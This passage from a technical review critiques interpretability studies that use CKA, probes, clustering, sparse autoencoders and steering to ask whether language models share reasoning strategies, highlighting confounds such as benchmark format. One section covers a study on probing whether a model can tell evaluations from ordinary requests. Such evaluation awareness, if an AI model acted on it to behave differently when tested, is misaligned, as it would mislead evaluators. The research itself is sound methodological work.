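| Models and problems | CKA, hard problems | CKA, easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| 14 models, all problems | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| Models of about 70 billion parameters | 0.901 | 0.839 |
| Four base models, without instruction tuning | 0.962 | 0.827 |
| 14 models, GSM8K only | 0.76 | 0.89 |

For the four base models, a problem is "hard" if none of them solved it and "easy" if all of them did. The score for hard problems exceeded the score for easy ones by 0.110 on ARC-Challenge, 0.084 on TruthfulQA and a negligible 0.007 on HellaSwag, but it was lower on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so successful models must work alike, while science and common-sense questions allow several lines of reasoning. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and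 say that it needs independent testing.

They also split each model's layers at a "decision" point, the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Mean CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the drop was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs.

Usama and Chang also tested whether a probe trained on one model could predict if another model would answer correctly. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. They then removed the directions the probe relied on, which changed 1.5% of answers on the problems that all 14 models had solved and 5.5% on a larger set. They concluded that the models share information about correctness but barely use it, and that similar representations reflect shared processing of inputs, not shared reasoning strategies.

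### Other explanations for the scores

Set size alone is unlikely to explain why CKA was higher for hard problems. CKA tends to be higher for smaller sets, and the hard set has 201 problems while the easy set has 224. But by Murphy and colleagues' formula, this difference can raise the chance level by at most 0.027, whatever the value of P, which is less than half the observed gap of 0.067. Among the base models, the easy set is smaller (100 problems against 173), so the bias should have narrowed the gap. Neighbour overlap, whose chance level here is only about 2%, was also higher for hard problems (0.645 against 0.584).

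The mix of benchmarks is a more serious confound. A mathematics problem and a HellaSwag passage differ so much in format that their hidden states are probably far apart in most models. If a set contains plenty of both, this contrast can make the models' tables similar. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the gap between hard and easy problems is 0.020, less than a third of the gap in the pooled data. CKA scores can't simply be averaged to get the pooled score, but the comparison suggests that much of the pooled gap could come from which benchmarks supplied the hard problems.

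However, splitting the data by benchmark brings back the problem of small sets, since each benchmark has only 200 problems. If hidden states effectively used 100 directions, the chance level would be 0.83 for a set of 20 problems and 0.45 for a set of 120. The reversal on GSM8K could therefore reflect a small number of easy problems rather than a small number of algorithms. The proposed explanation is also doubtful because the clock and pizza networks use different computations even for addition modulo a prime.

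Usama and Chang also compared untrained models, which had a mean CKA of 0.864 over all 800 problems, versus 0.612 for the trained ones. Untrained models have no reasoning strategies, so a CKA of 0.86 can't be evidence that models share one. Usama and Chang infer that training drives models apart from a common starting point set by their architecture.

Similarities among the inputs offer another explanation. If two prompts share most of their words, even a random network will tend to give them similar hidden states. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this effect in image networks. Two networks with randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it adapted to a related task. After the researchers used regression to remove the similarity of the images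 themselves, the random pair had a CKA of 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. Usama and Chang didn't make this adjustment, so we can't tell from their scores whether training makes models less alike in what they compute.

Another useful baseline is the similarity between copies of one model trained from different random starting weights. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (2026) includes this baseline in its comparison of small transformers with two kinds of recurrent network on modular arithmetic and other tasks.

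The drop after the decision point is also hard to interpret. All the hidden states come from the last token of the prompt, so "after" means in a later layer, not later in the written answer. The first layer where a probe can predict success isn't necessarily where the model chooses an answer. Late layers also prepare the next token, so two models could differ there because one begins with "The" and the other with a letter, even if they then write the same solution. Elsewhere, Usama and Chang give a mean CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

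The ablation provides little evidence about strategy. All 14 models solved only five of the problems, giving at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one answer. In the larger test, with eight models, 3% to 7% of answers changed. But the removed directions predict whether a model will be right rather than which answer it will give. A model could lose a signal of its own uncertainty and still choose the same option, so a low rate of change doesn't show that the rest of the shared representation is unused. Usama and Chang also didn't compare these changes with the effect of removing random directions.

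They explain the higher similarity on hard problems by attention entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its attention over the prompt. They argue that hard problems produce more diffuse attention, which makes models' hidden states more alike. They code difficulty as the number of models that solved the problem, so a high value means an easy problem. The correlation they report between entropy and difficulty is therefore negative, from −0.41 to −0.48 in the six models tested, even though entropy tends to be higher on harder problems.

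The explanation still rests only on a correlation, as they acknowledge, and prompt length could produce that correlation too. Attention spread evenly over L tokens has an entropy of log L, which is 3.9 for 50 tokens and 5.3 for 200. If the hard problems have longer prompts, their attention entropy would tend to be higher even if models attended to them in the same way.

Usama and Chang never identified the models' strategies, which is the largest gap in the evidence. They recorded which answers were correct, but didn't sort written solutions by approach or trace any mechanism. When two models' hidden states differ on an easy problem, the models may have solved it in different ways, or used the same method and stored the results differently.

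### The same function with different hidden states

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations, and different functions with the same hidden representations. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity between them. The first matrix turns an input x into a hidden state W₁x, and the second turns that into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ can change the hidden states a great deal, but it leaves every output unchanged because Q⁻¹Q cancels.

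Consider three networks that take in two numbers. Networks A and B both return their input unchanged, while network C swaps the two numbers. Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix:

| Network | W₁ | W₂ | Hidden state for (1, −1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0; 0, 1) | (1/5, 0; 0, 1) | (5, −1) | (1, −1) |
| B | (1, 0; 0, 5) | (1, 0; 0, 1/5) | (1, −5) | (1, −1) |
| C | (5, 0; 0, 1) | (0, 1; 1/5, 0) | (5, −1) | (−1, 1) |

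On the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the CKA between A and B is only 0.08, although the two networks always give the same output. The CKA between A and C is 1, although they compute different functions. Spread can also change while the function stays the same. The effective rank of A's four hidden states is 1.57 with the matrices in the table, but it would be 2 if both were identity matrices.

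Non-linear networks can also have different hidden states while classifying inputs the same way. Braun and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden states for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

Large language models also have non-linear layers, but in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for a class of models that includes them. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every output, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map converts one model's final hidden states into the other's. This map can still stretch some directions more than others, as in networks A and B, so CKA need not be 1. If the probabilities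 are only very close, there may be no linear map that even approximately relates the hidden states.

These proofs show what is possible, but not what training usually produces. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights limits the choice of hidden states. When they added random noise to the weights, the solutions with the lowest expected error all had the same table of dot products between the inputs' hidden states. These solutions minimise the sum of the squared entries of the hidden states and of W₂. In the example, that sum is about 105 for both A and B, but 10 for a network whose two matrices leave the numbers unchanged. Training that favours small weights could therefore make networks more alike. Robustness to noise in the inputs, or good performance on new data, doesn't impose the same limit.

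### Two ways of adapting one model

Comparing versions of the same model removes differences in architecture and original training data. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of improving a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Few-shot prompting puts worked examples before the question and leaves the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning trains the weights on examples. Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned the models to about the same accuracy as they reached with five examples in the prompt.

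The researchers used 9,181 questions from the MMLU benchmark, covering 57 subjects, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. Their clustering method groups points in dense regions and doesn't require choosing the number of clusters. They then used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the clusters matched known labels. The index is 0 for a match no better than chance and 1 for a perfect match.

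| Model | Early layers, match with subject, five examples | Late layers, match with answer letter, five examples | Late layers, match with answer letter, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | about 0.45 |

Without examples or fine-tuning, the match with subject was below 0.27. So few-shot prompting mainly sharpened grouping by subject in early layers, while fine-tuning mainly sharpened grouping by answer in late layers. In the largest model, the two methods produced similar late layers. Doimo and colleagues interpret the differences as different computational strategies for the same task.

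The geometry differs, but the clusters have simpler explanations. MMLU provides five examples for each subject, so five-example prompts on the same subject probably contain the same examples. This shared text could pull their hidden states together even if the model does nothing special with the subject. The clusters in late layers follow the letter the model is about to write, and the researchers note that such clusters become more distinct as a model grows more confident. Fine-tuning could therefore sharpen them by making the model more confident, without changing how it finds its answer.

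## Deduction, induction and abduction: clusters that follow the benchmark

Clusters that matched recognised kinds of reasoning would be better evidence of strategy than clusters that follow an answer letter. One old division separates deduction, induction and abduction, a term the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined. Each takes two of the same three statements and infers the remaining one, as the rules in *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022) make clear. With Peirce's example of a bag of beans:

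| Inference | Given | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans from this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans from this bag are white. |
| Abduction | All the beans from this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Induction can be wrong because the next bean from the bag may be black, and abduction because the white beans may have come from somewhere else. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives an everyday example of abduction, in which someone comes home to a wet lawn and infers that it rained. They would drop that inference if they learned that a neighbour had been watering the lawn.

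Deduction, induction and abduction are ways of reaching a conclusion, and the same question can sometimes be answered in more than one of these ways. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) counts a model's reasoning as deductive if every step follows logically from the question and the earlier steps, and the answer necessarily follows too. A model could answer a science question deductively by applying a general law, or it could generalise from similar cases it has seen.

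### Three clusters in Qwen3-14B

Sahoo and colleagues took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. The deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0, a set of logical questions about short passages. The inductive ones came from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The abductive ones came from αNLI, where the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains two observations. Qwen3-14B correctly answered 73.2% of the deductive questions, 93.6% of the inductive ones and 91.2% of the abductive ones.

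At each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the reasoning type from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Its accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32. At that layer, the hidden states for correctly answered questions formed three clusters, which the researchers estimated overlapped by less than 1.5%.

The rise from chance to 100% can be explained without appealing to reasoning. Every prompt ends with the same words, so the last token starts from the same vector whatever the question, and a probe at layer 0 can't do better than chance. Attention then adds information from the rest of the prompt, including its topic, layout and number of options.

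These hidden states came from before the model wrote its response, which could run to 2,048 tokens, so they could at most contain a plan. The researchers also switched off the model's thinking mode, because its reasoning might take a different form for each type of question and confound the results. But someone looking for different approaches might want to find exactly that kind of difference.

Sahoo and colleagues suspected the probe was detecting format, so they ran several checks. A probe trained to predict the benchmark instead of the reasoning type also scored 100%. When they kept only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, the probe still told them apart almost perfectly, so it must have used cues other than the number of options.

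The researchers also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, which cannot be right as described. Two options always mean αNLI, so the classifier should get all 250 of those questions right. It can get half of the other 500 right by always guessing one of the two remaining types, for a total of 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. A classifier that ignored its input would score 33.3%, which suggests an error in the code or the reporting. The researchers nevertheless cite the score as confirmation that a probe could exploit the number of options.

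### Removing the benchmark removes the label

The main evidence is a regression that predicts each hidden state from the question's benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's response. Sahoo and colleagues subtracted these predictions from the hidden states and trained new probes on the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% for both reasoning type and benchmark. They concluded that format explains all of the separation.

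The regression represents the benchmark by three columns of zeros and ones. Coding the reasoning type in the same way gives identical columns:

| Benchmark | Benchmark columns | Reasoning type | Reasoning-type columns | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 1, 0, 0 | Deductive | 1, 0, 0 | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0, 1, 0 | Inductive | 0, 1, 0 | 4 |
| αNLI | 0, 0, 1 | Abductive | 0, 0, 1 | 2 |

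Suppose one of the 5,120 numbers in the hidden state is 4, 5 and 6 for three LogiQA questions and 0, 1 and 2 for three ARC questions. With only the benchmark columns, the regression predicts each benchmark's mean, 5 for LogiQA and 1 for ARC. Subtracting these means leaves −1, 0 and 1 for both benchmarks. The remainders would be the same whether the original gap of 4 came from LogiQA's long passages, a mechanism the model uses only for deduction, or both.

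A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) shows that the example generalizes. If every class has the same mean vector, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the one used to train a logistic probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that the best-fitting logistic probe on such data gives every example the same score. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which slightly underestimates the differences between means, so a trace of those differences could survive. Apart from that, the probe had to fall to about chance, however the model was reasoning.

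The drop therefore doesn't show that format explains everything. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark columns may remove genuine signal, and suggest a follow-up that would subtract only the effects of option count and response length. That probably wouldn't settle the question, because LogiQA and ARC have the same number of options. Unless response length accounted for the difference between them, they would probably remain separable, and the reason could still be topic or vocabulary.

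The researchers have a better argument that the clusters follow the benchmark. They concede that ARC questions may involve a mixture of reasoning types. If so, a probe that tracked the reasoning itself should classify some of them as something other than "inductive", but at layer 32 their probe classified every one as inductive. This is good evidence that the probe used the benchmark rather than the reasoning, although the hidden states could still contain information about reasoning that the probe did not use.

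The clusters differ in intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which neighbouring points vary, and the subtraction barely changes this difference. Sahoo and colleagues estimated the dimensionality from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and got 20.6 for the deductive questions, 28.5 for the inductive and 33.6 for the abductive. They attribute this difference to format as well. But subtracting a benchmark's mean shifts the whole cluster without changing any distance inside it, so only the correction for response length could have altered the estimates. More varied subject matter might explain the differences, but the regression doesn't test that.

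### Written solutions and steering

Sahoo and colleagues ran two experiments in addition to the probe. In one, they wrote a short description of each reasoning type, such as applying a known rule to reach a necessary conclusion. They represented the descriptions and the written solutions with the model's last-layer hidden states, then assigned each solution to the closest description. The assigned type matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% for chance, and they inferred that the model uses a largely uniform strategy.

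By the paper's criterion, a match significantly above chance would mean that the model adapts its strategy. If the 42.5% figure covers all 750 solutions, its standard error under chance is about 1.7 percentage points, which puts it more than five standard errors above chance. Even that doesn't establish different strategies, since a solution to an αNLI question may resemble the abductive description simply because both mention hypotheses.

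The low match could also come from a poor measure. Suppose every solution used the intended type of reasoning, and the measure labelled 14% of them correctly and assigned the rest at random among the three types. It would match on 14% plus a third of the remaining 86%, or about 43%. The researchers did not test the measure on solutions whose type they knew, and because it relies on hidden states, it isn't independent of the geometry.

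The steering experiment used at most 15 problems that the model had got wrong. Pushing the hidden states from the centre of one cluster towards the centre of another corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. With 15 problems, the difference is a little more than one answer. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

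With 20 random directions, the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. A test this small can easily miss a real effect. The chosen direction also runs between two benchmarks, so it mixes differences in format with differences in reasoning. The share of solutions that changed type bears more directly on approach, but Sahoo and colleagues report only that it was comparable for the chosen and random directions.

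### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed because it is good at memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

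| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe is much better at memorising but in practice no better at grammar. Measuring selectivity as well as accuracy can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

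Assigning random labels to individual questions would not have exposed the problem with the three benchmarks. Sahoo and colleagues ran a similar check, shuffling the labels 5,000 times, and found that the real accuracy was far above chance (p < 0.0002). This rules out luck and memorisation, but a probe that distinguishes only between benchmarks would easily pass the same check.

The control has to randomise labels over whatever structure the probe might use. If all LogiQA questions were labelled "abductive", all ARC questions "deductive" and all αNLI questions "inductive", the probe would score 100% on these wrong labels too, and its selectivity would be zero.

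*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applies this principle to position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed the second control, so they detected something besides position. Shuffling labels within LogiQA, ARC or αNLI would change nothing, because all the questions in a benchmark share one label.

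In *Excess Separability*, Florian Braun (2026) adds a second control for comparing two sets of texts, which is the best classifier a researcher can build from surface differences alone. Braun studies whether probes can reveal that a model saw a benchmark during training. The method requires that a person who sees only the text of a question can't tell which set it came from. Sets drawn from different sources fail this requirement, and in Braun's view no statistical method can fix them.

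Braun's results also show that a correction for surface differences can be fragile when confounding is only partial. When Braun re-estimated the correction on different random splits of the data, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance results used to judge significance. Including this uncertainty raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

### Varying the label and the format separately

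Evidence that a probe tracks format does not mean that the model lacks the other information. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, showed this with probes meant to detect whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distinguishes tests from ordinary requests. Test questions usually have a rigid layout and ordinary requests don't, so Devbunova added ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions and conversational prompts from a test dataset. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

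| Training data | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual format | Requests, casual format | Requests, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and casual requests only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the format. The second, trained on data where format no longer predicted the label, learned some other difference between tests and requests. But all the ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, while the tests came from other datasets. The second probe may therefore have learned to recognise material from ShareGPT, since making the label independent of format does not remove other confounds.

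A sound test of reasoning types would keep the questions the same and vary only the strategy. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) created suitable problems in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, although they studied only the models' answers. They wrote 27 sets of terms, such as "balls", "are white" and "were in the bag", and put each set into eight patterns, giving 216 deduction and 216 abduction problems. In the patterns they list, both tasks start from the same pairs of premises. For example, given "All things that were in the bag are white" and "These balls are white", the best explanation is that the balls were in the bag, but no deductive conclusion about the bag follows.

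A probe can no longer separate the two types by topic or vocabulary, but it could still separate them by their answers. When the correct answer is not "neither", it is positive in three of the four abduction patterns but only one of the four deduction patterns. A researcher would therefore have to balance the answers too. Keeping only the problems a model answers correctly could also reintroduce a difference between the types, because the model may fail on different patterns in each task. GPT-4, without worked examples, solved 72.2% of the deduction problems and 41.7% of the abduction problems.

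The instructions must differ between the two tasks, and a probe can detect their wording. A researcher could write several versions of each instruction, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. People would also need to read the solutions to check that they use different approaches, since a model can ignore an instruction to reason in a particular way.

### Swapping hidden states between paired prompts

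Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, came closer to this design with multiple-choice questions. One prompt told the model to reason step by step and pick out the correct options, and the other told it to pick out the wrong ones. The question, options and language stayed the same, and the instructions differed by one word. They had considered pairing Chinese with English prompts, or direct answers with step-by-step reasoning, but decided that those pairs differed in too many other ways that a classifier could exploit.

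The researchers added a token with no learned meaning to the end of every prompt and padded the instructions so that the token was always in the same position. In Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, the token's hidden states for the two framings overlapped in early layers, separated clearly in middle layers and became less distinct later. Separation alone is unsurprising, because these hidden states can include information from the word that differs between the framings. The researchers therefore ran each prompt again and replaced the token's hidden states in the middle layers (11 to 20 in Qwen, 21 to 40 in GLM) with those from its partner prompt.

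The swap changed the answers. The table shows scores before and after it on English questions from MMLU and on Chinese medical questions:

| Model and questions | Accuracy, "pick correct" | Accuracy, "pick wrong" | Questions right under both, as a share of those right under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
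| GLM-4-9B, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| GLM-4-9B, medical | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |

In 14% to 27% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the swap also changed how many wrong options the model ruled out. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the question stayed the same and the swap changed the model's behavior.

Even so, the swap does not seem to have replaced one strategy with another. On the medical questions, Qwen did worse when looking for wrong options than when looking for correct ones. If the swap had transferred the weaker method, accuracy on the "pick correct" prompts should have fallen, but it rose by three points. Each prompt may instead have benefited from a second reading of the question. The scoring could also have contributed, because a question counted as correct only if two wordings of the same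 instruction both led to the right answer. Accuracy would therefore rise if the swap made the two wordings agree more often on questions that one already got right.

Gao and colleagues compared the swap with replacing the hidden state with zeros or with a random one of the token's other hidden states. Both replacements disrupted the responses more than the swap did. But a random hidden state will usually come from a different question, so this comparison mostly shows that the hidden state contains information about the question. Swapping between two wordings of the same instruction would test whether the framing itself matters.

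The study measured answers and how similar the responses were, but it did not sort the solutions by approach. A model told to pick out the wrong options can find the correct one by its usual method and then list the rest. If it does, it reasons the same way under both framings and only reports a different answer.

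## Kinds of step within a chain of thought

If every question in a benchmark has the same label, a probe can learn to recognise the benchmark instead of the type of reasoning. Labelling each step of a solution avoids this, because a single chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) may include different kinds of step, such as restating the problem, recalling a formula and doing a sum. The labels then vary within one question and one format.

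In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) labelled steps in this way and produced the strongest evidence so far that the geometry of hidden states reflects some aspect of reasoning. They studied three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B, on mathematics problems and on questions that require applying a theorem. For each model and dataset, they kept 500 to 700 solutions with correct answers.

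### Labelling and separating the steps

GPT-5 divided each solution into steps and labelled each by its function. The scheme has 28 labels, grouped under the four stages in George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*: understanding the problem, planning, carrying out the plan and looking back. The main tests use eight common labels.

Seven people checked a sample of 84 steps, with three labelling each one. At least two of the three agreed on 81 steps, and GPT-5's label matched the majority on 64 of the 84 (76%). Random labelling errors would make the kinds of step harder to separate. But if GPT-5 relied on stock phrases to choose labels, its errors could make the separation look better than it is.

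For each step, Jeong and colleagues took the hidden state at the middle token and rescaled it to length 1. Using up to 300 training steps of each kind, they found the directions that best separated the eight labels, then scored up to 60 new steps of each kind. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random step of one kind scores higher for that kind than a random step of any other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the middle layers:

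| Kind of step | Example | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Two numbers add up to 10" | 0.929 | 0.995 | 0.909 |
| Direct mapping | Writing that as x + y = 10 | 0.815 | 0.875 | 0.822 |
| Decomposition | Dividing a heptagon into triangles | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.841 |
| Recall | The area of a circle is πr² | 0.877 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
| Deduction | x is a whole number above 3, so x ≥ 4 | 0.899 | 0.883 | 0.842 |
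| Algebraic manipulation | x + y = 10, so y = 10 − x | 0.862 | 0.932 | 0.850 |
| Arithmetic | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.906 |
| Final answer | "Therefore x = 3 and y = 7" | 0.956 | 0.960 | 0.972 |

Separation was weaker in the early and late layers. The probes trained on Qwen3-8B also averaged 0.888 and 0.904 on two other benchmarks. They scored 0.920 on steps that contained a factual error and 0.937 on sound steps from the same failed solutions. The hidden states therefore indicate what kind of step the model is writing, whether or not the step is correct.

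A method that searches for directions separating the kinds of step could find some that contribute almost nothing to the overall spread. The researchers therefore kept only the eight directions along which the hidden states varied most, chosen without the labels. The average scores were still 0.794, 0.807 and 0.744 for the three models, in the order of the table, so the kind of step contributes to the spread itself.

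### Wording, position and earlier text

Some kinds of step have a typical vocabulary and a typical place in the solution. Jeong and colleagues measured how far each of these goes by training classifiers on the words of a step alone and on its position alone. They compared them with hidden states averaged over the tokens of each step:

| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
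| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

A classifier that uses only the words in a step achieves 76% to 90% of the hidden states' margin above chance. The rest of the margin need not reflect the model's reasoning, because the word classifier doesn't use word order or earlier text, while the hidden states depend on both. A fairer comparison would use a text classifier that also takes the preceding sentences as input.

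Two other controls address the role of wording. The first used only steps containing words typical of a different kind, and the scores were 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. The second compared each step with one of another kind that shared much of its wording, and with one of the same kind that was worded differently. For all eight kinds, the typical step scored closer to its own kind, but the confidence interval included zero for recall, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic. Among Qwen3-8B's steps from the same fifth of a solution, scores ranged from 0.916 to 0.973, so position cannot explain most of the separation.

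Identical tokens also have different hidden states in different kinds of step. Jeong and colleagues selected common words, such as "so", "that" and "the", that occur in both deduction and decomposition. In Qwen3-8B, these words' states from the two kinds of step were mixed in the early layers, separated in the middle and later layers, and became more mixed again in the last. The separation can't come from the word itself, which is the same in both, but it could come from the surrounding words.

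To test the influence of earlier text directly, the researchers stopped the first token of each step from attending to the 30 tokens before it, without changing the written solution. The score for the step's own kind fell by 0.44 on average, and the fall was significant for five of the eight kinds. Blocking a random earlier passage usually had a smaller effect, though fewer steps were suitable for that test.

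They repeated the experiment on passages from the first Harry Potter novel, labelled as questions, assertions and so on, and found no overall fall. But the probe for those labels reached only 0.665 at its best layer, so its score had much less room to drop.

The masking experiment shows that earlier text shapes the hidden state at the start of a step, but not that the model uses this part of the state to carry out the step. The researchers did not steer along the directions they found. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026), which probes for seven reasoning functions, cautions that a high probe score does not mean the model has entered a distinct stage. The labels come from the text, so they describe parts of an approach rather than a mechanism.

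### Steering reflection and backtracking

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model's hidden states also changed the kinds of step it took. They studied reflection, in which a model checks its earlier reasoning, and backtracking, in which it drops one approach and tries another. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Because each state can use only a few vectors, researchers hope that each vector will represent one recognisable property.

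Zhang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2,048 vectors on the hidden states at the ends of steps, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's solutions to 500 mathematics problems. The training used no labels. GPT-5 then labelled the steps, and the researchers averaged the vectors that were active mainly during reflection. With this average as w, they changed the hidden state at the end of each step to

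h′ = h + α(w·h)w

A strength α of −1 removes the part of h that lies along w, if w has length 1, and a positive α increases it. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of α, but its results fit the version here.) On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the average number of reflection steps rose steadily with α:

| Strength α | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
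| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The same vector also worked on other subjects. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it raised the number of reflection steps from 53.2 to 62.8 or lowered it to 45.4, depending on the vector's sign.

This is causal evidence about what the model writes, but it may concern little more than the first word of each step. The researchers steered the final layer at the end of each step, which directly changes only the next step's first token. This can make the model more likely to write "Wait", but it can affect later reasoning only through that word. The labels are also closely tied to such words. A list of keywords, including "Wait", "verify" and "Alternatively", agreed with the language models' labels on more than 85% of steps.

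The effect was not specific to the reflection vector either. Zhang and colleagues also looked for vectors that made the model more certain of its next token, without using the reflection labels. Steering with these cut reflection from 90.5 steps to 33.8 and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9. The drop in reflection was larger than the reflection vector produced at any strength in the table. The paper reports no test with random directions, so it is unclear how much any push of similar size would change the counts.

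*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that many supposed reasoning features respond to wording. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 dictionary features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. Inserting a few associated words into ordinary text activated between 45% and 90% of them. They then used another language model to analyse 248 of the remaining features. It wrote ordinary text that activated each feature and paraphrased reasoning so that it no longer did. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

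The test is strict, since a feature could track reasoning in most text and still fail on examples written to defeat it. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that a vector averaged from several features, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, captures reasoning, but it shows why such a vector should be tested to see whether it only tracks wording.

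Researchers choose the number of vectors in a dictionary, so that number does not show how many strategies there are. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses dictionaries of only 5 to 50 vectors, and their size sets in advance how many reasoning mechanisms the researchers expect to find.

### Prototypes that follow the question

Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, looked for strategies in changes to hidden states. They gave Llama 3 8B each training question twice, once with "Let's think step by step" and once without, and subtracted one hidden state from the other at layer 16. They then clustered the differences with k-means and called the cluster centres "reasoning prototypes", taking each to represent a strategy.

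For a new question with hidden state h, the steering vector is the sum of the projections of h onto the prototypes μ₁ to μₖ:

v = Σ (h·μⱼ / ‖μⱼ‖²) μⱼ

Accuracy rose on both sets of mathematics problems. The comparison method adds the average of all the differences, the same for every question:

| Questions and prompt | No steering | Average difference | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, "step by step" | 71% | 75% | 78% |
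| GSM8K, neutral | 68% | 74% | 78% |
| GSM8K, "answer immediately" | 11% | 18% | 21% |
| AQuA-RAT, "step by step" | 49% | 50% | 53% |
| AQuA-RAT, neutral | 46% | 50% | 53% |
| AQuA-RAT, "answer immediately" | 29% | 30% | 31% |

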